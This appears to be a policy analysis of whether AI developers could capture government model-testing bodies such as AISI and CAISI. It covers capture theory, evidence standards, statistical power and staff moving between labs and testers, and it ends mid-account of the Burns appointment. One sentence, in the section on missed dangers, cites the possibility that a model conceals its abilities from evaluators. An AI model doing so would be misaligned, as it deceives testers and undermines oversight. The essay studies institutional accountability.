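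This matters more when officials have wider discretion. In October the British government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, in Smith's account, would give it "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to run tests. Smith objected to the lack of democratic scrutiny, but a vague power also makes it easier for officials to excuse a favoured company in private, without openly breaking a rule.

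Sexton accepts much of this, acknowledging in the memo that a government agency may be slow and that a president could use the power to release models for reasons other than safety. But Sexton replies that the government already has a veto, as the Fable order showed, and uses it without a consistent test or a public explanation. On this view, the power worth capturing already exists, and a statute would at least attach rules to it. Time limits and published reasons would also make favouritism easier to notice.

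This is a good answer for the United States, although a new testing law would not by itself stop a president from issuing another export order. It is weaker for Britain, where AISI cannot delay a release and a law might give it new power that firms would want to influence.

Supporters of compulsory testing could make the testing body less attractive to capture by asking only for a right of access to models, rather than a power over their release. A right of access would be enough to stop a developer from shutting testers out. The Ada Lovelace Institute rejects that compromise because it sees little point in finding a dangerous model that nobody can stop. That is a serious argument for letting officials act on test results, but the fear of losing access supports only a power to see the model.

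## The case that industry sets the agenda whatever the law says

Some writers think developers' influence matters most before testing begins, when officials decide which harms to test for, which experts to consult and which remedies are realistic. If so, a testing body could have full legal access to every model, test each one honestly, and still look only for the dangers that companies want governments to worry about. Critics and supporters of compulsory testing, by contrast, both tend to assume that the law largely determines how much influence developers have over testers.

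The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, holds a strong version of this view. Its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that in 2023 the fear that AI might threaten humanity's existence often displaced concern about harms that companies were already causing. In the institute's view, this fear also drew governments closer to the industry, because companies led most of the work on safety and did it voluntarily. The institute says the British and American testing bodies set many of their standards with firms such as Scale AI and Anthropic. The evidence it cites is two American announcements, one of a partnership and one of testing agreements, which show that officials worked with the companies but not who chose the tests.

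### Information capture and cultural capture

Wei and colleagues describe two kinds of influence that could work this way. The first is information capture, which is influence gained by controlling what a regulator knows or how it frames a problem. A company can emphasise some problems over others (agenda-setting), withhold or selectively release facts (information management), or send officials more material than they can read (information overload).

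Suppose a testing body has the budget for two new sets of tests next year. A developer holds a workshop for the testers on biological weapons and cyberattacks, with good data and helpful engineers, but offers nothing on how police forces or welfare offices use its model. The testers choose biology and cybersecurity. Everything they heard may have been true, and a legal right to examine the model would not have changed their choice. Wei and colleagues interviewed an AI ethics researcher who described a similar pattern in policy debates. The researcher said that attention to generated text and images let people ignore surveillance and military uses, and that companies claimed those uses had nothing to do with them.

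Cultural capture works through shared backgrounds, friendships and status. Suppose the same testing body asks outsiders what to test. An engineer from a developer proposes a new measure of hacking ability. A lawyer for benefit claimants proposes checking whether the model gives worse advice to people who write poor English. The officials have the same training as the engineer and know her from conferences, so they find her idea rigorous and the lawyer's vague. Nobody has lobbied them, and they may not notice that they favoured her.

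Both examples are hypothetical. Seven of the experts interviewed were concerned about the influence of technical or social status, and some described executives dismissing outside experts as out of date. But none suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way that earlier research found financial regulators had identified with banks.

### What 17 interviews can show

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry might influence policy, then asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing.

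Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with policymakers, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials, came up in 10, and information management in nine.

One interviewee thought companies preferred to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military using its own statistics, which the military knows far better and can always add to. Any debate about test scores similarly favors whoever can run the most tests. Other interviewees worried that companies' voluntary commitments effectively set the agenda for regulation.

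These counts show which channels the interviewees, who were informed outsiders, considered important, but not how often companies used them or whether any policy changed as a result. The table may have prompted some answers, the sample was not random, and nobody from a leading developer gave the industry's view. The United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI, so the interviews are better evidence about lobbying over future rules than about how testers behave. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it was.

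### What a count of news reports can show

In their 2026 study *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They applied the list to 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so the combined total is a poor measure of how common lobbying is.

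The labels also required much judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This process made the final list more careful, but another pair of readers might well have produced a different one.

Some of the mechanisms are also not capture in themselves. Disregard for existing laws was among the most frequent, but a company that breaks a privacy law has not captured the regulator unless it also influences how the regulator responds. "Government adopting industry framing" is closer to a captured agenda, and in eight articles it appeared alongside the argument that competitiveness should come before oversight. Even then, a minister who talks about competitiveness may have believed in it before meeting any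 lobbyists.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. They may be right, though the counts alone do not support this.

A European example in their paper is more relevant to testing because it concerns a law with compulsory powers. Companies helped to draft the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Birhane and colleagues, successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections became optional. If so, the AI Office gained the power to demand access to models while one class of harm became a lower priority for checking. The paper does not establish that the companies caused the change, since governments and other groups also had views on the code.

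*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. The study examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to American federal agencies in 40 consultations on AI. Business comments cited less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study could not detect what companies told officials in private, where Wei's interviewees thought much of the influence lay.

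### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies may also use the language of safety to argue against binding rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how techniques that companies present as protecting the public can also help them avoid or shape regulation. Model testing is one of its main examples.

They describe a circular argument. Companies promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability, which implies that the tests are reliable. When legislators propose binding rules, the companies reply that the science of testing is too immature. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023 and urged the government to help it mature. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of SB 1047, a California safety bill, that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary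 system look more scientific, and companies can argue that binding rules should wait for the next round of results.

On this account, a government testing body can help the industry without weakening its tests, because its scientists lend credibility to a system in which companies still make the decisions. Yew and Judge fear that the body's role could change from ensuring safety to convincing the public that the companies' own arrangements are enough.

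They do not claim that the tests are useless or that the people who promote them are insincere. The two things companies say about testing can also both be true, because a test may be good enough to justify caution by a developer but too imprecise to establish whether the developer has broken the law. By June 2026, Anthropic had stopped asking for delay and wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models.

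A company that stops opposing a law can still influence what the law contains. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that with OpenAI's blueprint for regulation, "a frontier developer offered a full framework" while Washington was still looking for an approach. The blueprint gave testers no veto. A busy legislator who started from it might come to see a veto as the extreme option, even though Anthropic was asking for one at the same time.

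### OpenAI's "front door"

The remaking of the American testing body in 2025 looks at first like a clear case of agenda-setting by industry. In March, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan, including "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute as a single "front door" to the federal government, where companies could choose to have their models tested. Under the proposal, officials would also check foreign models for back doors, which are hidden ways of controlling a system or getting into it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a reporter that the institute could be the main point of contact between the government and the private sector (Insurance Journal, 2025).

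Less than three months later the institute became CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and look for back doors in adversaries' systems.

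The resemblance is close, but influence is only one possible explanation. OpenAI was writing to an administration whose views were already public, and its letter opens with a quotation from one of President Trump's executive orders. It may have been telling officials what they wanted to hear. Think tanks and campaign groups also sent suggestions, and Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, found that submissions from across these groups shared several themes. OpenAI also wanted participating companies to be protected from liability and from some state laws, which the department's statement did not mention.

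### Governments' own reasons

Those who deny that industry has captured the agenda reply that governments study catastrophic risks because there is evidence for them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites AISI's finding that leading models could complete cybersecurity tasks that normally require more than ten years of professional experience. AISI's later results on simulated company networks are more alarming. A government would be making a serious mistake if it ignored these results because companies also talk about cyber risk.

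Security agencies also had their own concerns. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a testing group that includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2026 the Trump administration, which had dismissed talk of AI safety, turned to CAISI for reviews of new models. By then the NSA was using one new model to search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported. Officials who can see how a model affects widely used software can judge its importance without relying on a company. The government's priorities also shaped the agreements with developers that CAISI renegotiated, as the new terms reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan, according to NIST.

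The industry doesn't have a single agenda to impose, either. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* notes that the investor Marc Andreessen has called both "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" the enemy. AI Now itself reports that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, although the bill applied only to the largest companies and a narrow class of advanced models. AI Now takes this opposition as proof that the industry's earlier support for regulation was shallow. The opposition also suggests that rules about catastrophic risk can cost companies money, which makes them an odd choice of distraction.

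Outside experts are sometimes consulted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large review of the evidence on AI risks, lists about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies among its reviewers, but the list does not show whose comments changed the text.

Accusations that industry sets the agenda are also hard to disprove, because critics could make them about almost any harm a testing body chose to study. AI Now thinks the focus on extinction suited companies. One of Wei's interviewees complained instead that companies treated demographic diversity in generated text and images as "the holy grail" of AI ethics, which distracted from deeper problems.

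The reply from evidence also has a weakness, because testers mostly find what they look for. AISI has strong results on hacking partly because it has spent years building networks for models to attack. If no testing body puts similar effort into checking whether models treat benefit claimants fairly, governments will have little evidence of unfairness and may conclude it is a smaller problem. Companies also cite national security when they argue against regulation, so a government's sincere concern about it may still suit them.

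A testing law could name the harms that officials must study, including some that companies would rather ignore. But somebody would have to persuade legislators to include those harms. One European policy expert told Wei and colleagues that the stage before anyone has drafted a law may matter most, and that the most powerful companies could be more involved in it than other groups.

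## What evidence would show that a testing body has been captured

Critics can accuse a testing body of capture whether it is strict or lenient, and whichever harms it studies, so judging these accusations requires a standard of proof. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and David Moss of Harvard Business School have proposed a demanding one, based on their studies of older American agencies.

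### Carpenter's standard

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that anyone who claims an agency is captured should first give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. "Testers should serve the public" fails this requirement because it rules nothing out. A better account might be that the public is safer if testers report serious weaknesses within a month of a model's launch, unless the report would help attackers. Opponents could challenge this by showing that such reports had led to attacks anyway.

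The accuser then has to show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Suppose a testing body that had followed the one-month rule began holding each report until the developer agreed to its release. One late report would not be enough, because Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens consistently or repeatedly.

Finally, the accuser has to show that the industry intended the change, acted to bring it about, and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it by doing so. In this example, the evidence might be letters in which developers asked for the delay to protect their sales, and minutes showing that officials agreed for that reason. Without such records, the change could equally have come from a cautious official, a shortage of staff or a minister's order.

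People who allege capture often skip this last requirement. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the railways' regulator, predicting that the regulator would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but as Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only what one interested observer expected. If a developer predicted in a leaked memo that AISI would become easier to deal with, the memo would be weak evidence for the same reason.

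Few cases meet the whole standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, Erickson's model for a captured AI regulator, probably comes closest in the United States. They say that even in that case, proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy is still hard to find.

They accept that requiring intent may lead them to miss real cases, but consider false accusations the more common mistake. The requirement also excludes much of what Wei and colleagues call cultural capture. By this standard, officials who prefer an engineer's proposal because they share her training are captured only if companies deliberately cultivated that preference for their own benefit. Intent matters more in deciding whom to blame than in deciding whether to repair a testing body, since a biased test is just as misleading if nobody planned the bias.

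The public interest is also harder to define for some testing bodies than for others. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that it be defined by the statutes a legislature has passed, and that the test be whether special interests have pushed policy away from what the legislature intended. That would work for the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. But AISI has no statute of its own, and CAISI takes its directives from the commerce secretary, who can change them. A testing law would therefore make capture easier to prove, whether it made capture more or less likely.

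### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss distinguish between capture that makes regulation worse than it should be and capture that makes it worse than having none. They call the first weak and the second strong. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, express the difference with a simple formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the harm that capture does to it. The regulation is worth having if B − K is at least some minimum, η. Capture is strong when

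B − K − C < η

and weak when the regulation still clears the minimum despite the harm.

Capture is strong when it leaves the public worse off than having no law, and weak when the law still does more good than harm. Suppose a testing law brings benefits worth £100 million a year and costs £40 million, for a net benefit of £60 million. If capture does £30 million of harm a year, the law is still worth £30 million and the capture is weak. If capture does £70 million of harm, the public is £10 million worse off than with no law, and the capture is strong. The distinction depends on the net benefit that remains, not on how far industry has bent a rule, so the same £30 million of harm would be strong capture under a law whose net benefit was only £20 million before capture.

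Weak capture is a reason to repair a testing body, while strong capture is a reason to abolish or replace it. Lenient testing could amount to strong capture if favourable reports persuaded hospitals and banks to trust dangerous models that they would otherwise have checked themselves. Severe testing could also amount to strong capture if expensive tests shut out so many competitors that the loss of competition outweighed the gain in safety.

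People who oppose any testing law because they expect companies to capture it are, in effect, predicting strong capture. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They found little credible evidence of it in the agencies their book covers, though they think some weak capture may affect most regulation. Their sample is mostly American and includes no AI testing body, but their findings are a reason for critics to explain why testing would be unusually vulnerable.

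### Why critics think the label is overused

In *Corralling Capture* (2013), Stanford law professor Engstrom calls the idea of capture "much-abused" and writes that solid evidence for Stigler's theory is surprisingly hard to find. Scattered groups often do well, and concentrated industries sometimes lose spectacularly. The newer theories of cultural capture seem to him hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion.

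Capture is hard to prove partly because showing influence requires estimating what officials would have done without the lobbying, as Cary Coglianese points out in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. He adds that even the benefit to industry can be unclear. If lobbying reduces the cost of a rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, companies are better off than under the stricter rule but worse off than with no rule. No index ranks American agencies by how captured they are.

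Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, uses data on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that organisations are more likely to call a process captured when they have failed to get what they wanted from it. A developer whose model got a bad report would be tempted to do the same, as would a campaign group whose main concern the testers had ignored. Reiss (2014) objects that using the word "capture" condemns close relations between regulators and industry in advance, although such relations can help the public.

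Historians have overturned at least one famous example of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the airwaves to broadcasting, and later writers commonly attributed this to established stations that wanted to keep rivals out. Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the records and found essentially no evidence for that explanation. Every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision, partly because opening new frequencies would have raised costs.

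Testing bodies could still be captured. Engstrom worries most about small decisions that few people see, such as whether to take enforcement action against one company. General rules get more scrutiny, because American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. Much of a testing body's work consists of small decisions, such as how long to spend on a model, whether a weakness counts as serious and what to leave out of the published report. Officials usually make these decisions without a hearing or a public record.

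### Signs that outsiders could look for

Outsiders rarely see the letters and minutes that would prove intent, so they have to start from how a testing body behaves. Behaviour that matches what industry wants is not enough to show capture, because, as *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) observes, the public and an industry sometimes want the same thing. At least five signs are worth recording, though each could have an innocent explanation.

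The most direct sign is that testers rate similar weaknesses more severely in one company's model than in another's, for example by calling one "serious" and the other "moderate". Axios noted that CAISI has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. If CAISI consistently judged foreign models more harshly than American ones, that would invite suspicion. But ratings can also differ because the models do, and a company that spends more on safeguards should get better reports. A company that gives testers more time and fuller access may get worse reports, because the testers will find more.

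Publication delay is another sign. A report that appears months after launch is of little help to customers who have already installed the model. Damaging reports usually should take longer than favourable ones, even if that looks bad, because the developer needs time to fix a weakness before attackers can read about it. The delay after the fix is therefore more revealing than the total delay. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses evaluators who work inside companies, accepts that developers may want to review findings to protect sensitive information, but warns that overly restrictive terms could delay disclosure.

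Findings that disappear after the developer reviews a draft may also be a sign of pressure, although the developer may have proved the testers wrong, or the passage may have explained too clearly how to carry out an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to place independent evaluators inside their companies, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that disputes over publication already threaten the evaluators' independence. Honest corrections should sometimes make a model look worse, so a long series of changes that all favour the developer would be hard to explain as error-checking.

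Even an honest testing body will miss some dangers that somebody else finds later, though these misses can look like negligence or worse in hindsight. No set of tests covers everything a model can do, and users often discover new ways to draw out its abilities after release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also raises the possibility that a model could conceal its abilities from evaluators. A miss would be much more suspicious if the testers had planned a test that would have caught the problem and dropped it at the developer's request.

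The last sign is testers going to work for the developers whose models they tested. A tester who writes a mild report in March and joins the developer in September looks compromised, although studies of the revolving door in other industries are needed to judge how often such moves affect decisions. Honest testers will take the same jobs, because few employers other than frontier developers want their skills. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes excluding everyone who has had connections with a frontier developer as impractical and undesirable.

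Critics who look for any of several signs of capture will often find one, even in an honest testing body. If each of the five signs had a 5% chance of appearing by luck, independently of the others, an honest body would have about a 23% chance of showing at least one. Critics would be more convincing if they named the sign in advance and then checked for it.

### Comparisons that would be harder to explain away

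A second body could test the same models without knowing what the first had found. If it repeatedly found dangers that the first had missed or played down, mostly in one company's models, chance would be an unlikely explanation. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar check for test results that organisations submit, in which an independent evaluator would repeat 2% of the tests and flag any result outside the reported margin of error. For a body that has completed 40 evaluations, 2% is less than one, so government testers would have to repeat a far larger share.

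*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) makes a revealing comparison of this kind, between the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same American banks. Since the 1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both rate a bank's soundness on the same scale. The law fixes the rotation, so a bank cannot choose the gentler examiner, and neither examiner regularly arrives when the bank is in worse shape.

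Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The gap was largest in the score for a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government rescue money, which suggests that the leniency did harm. Without this evidence, the gap in ratings could have meant that federal examiners were too harsh.

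The study attributed the leniency mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy, and also to their smaller staffs and budgets, though it may look like capture by local banks. It found no support for the revolving door as a cause. An earlier version by Agarwal and colleagues had concluded that capture could explain some of the differences between states. The rotation provided good evidence that one regulator was more lenient, but much weaker evidence of the reason.

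AI testers could be compared more cleanly than bank examiners. Agarwal and colleagues say the ideal would be to send both examiners to the same bank at the same time, which rotating them only approximates. Two testing bodies could examine identical copies of a model in the same week, with the same safeguards removed and the same time limit, and neither would see the other's results until both had finished. Hiding the developer's identity would also be useful, but difficult, because experienced testers can often recognise a model from its answers.

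However, the developer would have to give both bodies access. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI lost early access in September, which would have prevented it from checking CAISI's findings on the newest models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint testing exercises. But a joint exercise is not a blind retest, and teams that plan a test together can overlook the same danger.

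Researchers could also compare a testing body's reports before and after a rule change. Agarwal and colleagues found that bank supervision became more lenient after state and federal examiners began rotating instead of both visiting every period. If a country made testing compulsory and its testers then reported more serious weaknesses, that might mean they had previously softened their findings to protect their access.

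A rise in serious findings after testing becomes compulsory might also mean that the models had become more dangerous, which is a serious complication when abilities change as quickly as they did between April and December 2026. A second country that kept voluntary testing would help to separate this explanation from the effect of the law. If serious findings rose from 20% to 40% of reports in the country that changed its law and from 20% to 35% in the one that did not, only five percentage points of the 20-point rise could plausibly come from the law. Testers could also re-examine an older model under the new rules, although their methods would have improved in the meantime.

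Another comparison is between testers with and without industry ties. Models should be assigned to testers at random for this comparison, because managers may otherwise give the hardest ones to former developer staff, who know the systems best. A cheaper method would be to give both groups the same test results, with the companies' names removed, and ask them to rate how serious the problems were. If testers with ties gave lower ratings, that would show that the groups judged the results differently, but not which group was right. Former insiders may be too forgiving, or they may recognise when an alarming result is harmless.

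These designs can establish that testers treated some companies more gently than others, and sometimes that a change in the law or in staffing was the reason. They can't show what a company intended, so Carpenter's final requirement would still depend on documents and witnesses.

### How many tests would be enough

Frontier developers release few models, so even a well-designed comparison may be too small to detect bias. Suppose a researcher examines 20 evaluations of models from companies with close ties to a testing body, and 20 of models from other companies. The models in both groups are equally dangerous, but the testers are biased and, on average, report a serious problem in four evaluations from the first group and eight from the second.

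By the usual convention, the researcher accepts a difference as real only if luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Four adverse findings against eight does not pass, because luck would produce a gap that large about 17% of the time. If the first group had four, the second would need at least ten. Actual results vary around the average, so some studies would pass, but the researcher would detect a twofold bias only about 28% of the time.

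Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and p̄ for their average, a standard formula for the number of evaluations needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. Detecting a difference between rates of 0.2 and 0.4 requires about 82 evaluations in each group, or 164 in total.

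CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If these divided evenly into two comparable groups, they would be only about a quarter of the number needed. The actual shortfall is larger, because this calculation treats every evaluation as independent. CAISI has agreements with just five developers, and successive models from one company tend to resemble each other. One unusually careful company could therefore account for the whole difference between the groups.

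A small sample can still reveal gross favouritism. With 20 evaluations in each group, a researcher would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 50%. Having two bodies test the same models would also help, because differences between the models would no longer obscure differences between the testers. But a testing body could consistently favour one company by a modest amount for years before researchers could detect it.

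### What secrecy does to the evidence

Outsiders do not have the results of all 40 evaluations, and CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House has not released the voluntary framework it completed in August. The administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them under freedom of information law, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without knowing the original policy, nobody outside government can show that officials have departed from it.

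Accusations of capture are harder to support when a testing body keeps some of its reports secret, because the published ones may not be typical. If a body completes 40 evaluations and publishes ten, all of them mild, it may have buried the harsh ones to please developers. It may also have withheld them because they described attacks that still worked, or the models may have done well. Critics told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that they feared officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry. That fear is reasonable, but it is not evidence that anyone has changed a finding.

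A testing body's defenders have no better evidence. If officials checked 40 evaluations, they would find no significant bias about 72% of the time even with the twofold bias in the example above. The lack of an incriminating letter is equally uninformative if outsiders cannot see the letters.

AISI is somewhat easier to check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates its accountability as adequate, citing its published evaluations and its testing software, Inspect, which anyone can use. Other researchers can therefore repeat some of its work on publicly available models, but not its tests of unreleased models or models without safeguards.

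Some of this secrecy is necessary, but much of the evidence about capture is safe to release. A public register could, without describing any attacks, list when testers received each model, when they reported, a severity grade, and how many findings changed after the developer's review and in which direction. Engstrom did something similar by building the first large dataset of American fraud cases in which private citizens sue on the government's behalf. The Justice Department decides which of these cases to join, largely out of public view, and before the dataset existed even Congress had no overall picture.

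Someone with access to the secret files would still have to investigate the suspicious cases, and Carpenter doubts that any existing institution is ideal for this. He writes in ProMarket that courts are poorly suited to the work, that the government's own inspectors general may be too busy, and that universities increasingly depend on money from governments and companies. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that state regulators raised a similar objection to the bank study, because two of its four authors worked for the Federal Reserve system, which supplied some of the federal examiners in the comparison.

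## Does staff movement between AI firms and testing bodies bias the tests?

Many people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, and many could get a job at one. A testing body that hires them gains knowledge it would struggle to find elsewhere. But it also employs people who have friends at the companies they test and may want to work there later. This could bias the tests in several ways, each of which would show up differently in the results.

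### How a job could affect a test

The most familiar worry is that testers will stay loyal to a past employer. A tester who spent several years at a developer may believe her former colleagues' explanation of an odd result more readily than a stranger's. If so, she is likely to grade that company's models more leniently than its rivals', though the gap will probably shrink the longer she has been away. A tester who left on bad terms might grade them more harshly.

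A tester who hopes for an industry job has a reason to be lenient to any company that might hire her, including ones where she has never worked. That leniency should be greatest when developers are hiring heavily and when she is about to leave. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower could expose. An official who hopes for a job only has to notice what happened to earlier colleagues and follow the industry's norms.

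The hope of an industry job could also make testers tougher. If companies hire officials for their skill, officials can best attract offers by doing good work, an idea economists call the human capital hypothesis. A tester who breaks safeguards that nobody else could break will impress developers, including the one that built them. On this view, testers who later join the industry should produce tougher results than those who stay in government.

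In AI testing, both incentives could affect a single report. A tester might find a serious weakness, tell the developer about it privately, and then agree to call it "moderate" in the published version. The developer would have seen her skill and have reason to be grateful. The bias would appear only in the severity grades and in what she left out, so counting the weaknesses she found would not reveal it.

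Testers who trained at developers may also share the developers' assumptions about which dangers are realistic, a form of cultural capture that involves no favours. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) studied the heads of the main divisions of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. They thought it would be hard for one official to do a company a favour, because SEC staff work closely together and several layers of managers review their work. They considered the choice of priorities much more vulnerable. Testers with shared assumptions would treat every company alike, so the problem would not show up in a comparison of grades between companies, but only as a danger that nobody had tested for.

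Departing staff can also take knowledge with them. Critics quoted in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* fear that former regulators will use inside information to help a new employer. AISI's former testers know its confidential methods, so a developer that hired one could prepare its next model for the tests, even if the tester had been completely fair while in government.

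### Who has moved

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), made the most prominent move from a testing body to a developer. When she left in February 2025, Insurance Journal reported that she had overseen the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test models before release. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reports that she joined Anthropic in March. Concordia's short biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*, lists her as Head of Beneficial Deployments there. No public evidence suggests that she favoured Anthropic, and the institute also had an agreement with OpenAI, its main rival. Still, she joined Anthropic only about a month after leaving a job in which she had overseen both companies' agreements.

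Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the same institute, was by June 2025 in charge of machine learning safety and evaluations at Scale AI, which makes tests for AI models but is not a frontier developer. In a podcast interview, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), she began to describe the institute's agreements with "we" and then switched to "they". This suggests that people can keep old loyalties after leaving government, as well as after joining it.

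Paul Christiano moved in the other direction. He formerly led OpenAI's work on model alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and helped invent a training method that developers now use widely. In 2024, the Commerce Department announced his appointment as the institute's head of AI safety in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He still held the post in the summer of 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

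AISI has recruited senior staff from developers too. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the AI Security Institute. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, then became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023, started at AISI the following April and later became its chief scientist. In 2026 he announced that he was leaving to set up an alignment research nonprofit. So neither has gone back to a developer. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from government instead. He was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence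 agency.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of these moves. AISI reports that its technical staff have worked in industry, universities and nonprofit labs, but does not give proportions. The cases above involve people whose appointments attracted publicity, so they can't show how many ordinary testers come from developers or leave to join one within a year.

AISI's known results are some evidence against the idea that testers simply favor their former employers. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI reported the flaws in OpenAI's model even though AISI's chief technology officer used to work at OpenAI. But the developers wrote those documents and chose what to include. AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding,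 so its longer list does not show that its staff are more independent.

There is better evidence for shared assumptions, because Irving has described his own. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls this "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks developers' safety teams work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. Irving was writing about research rather than model testing. Such assumptions can fade, since two years outside a developer seem to have changed his mind, but a newcomer may have influence before they do. In Irving's first few days at AISI, officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. This was a sensible use of an expert, since they wanted the technical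 details to be right.

### The Burns and Clifford cases

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. His appointment ended within days, and accounts of what happened conflict.

In one version, the White House forced him to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, attributes this account to the Washington Post. Transformer also reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the secretary of war had declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain.

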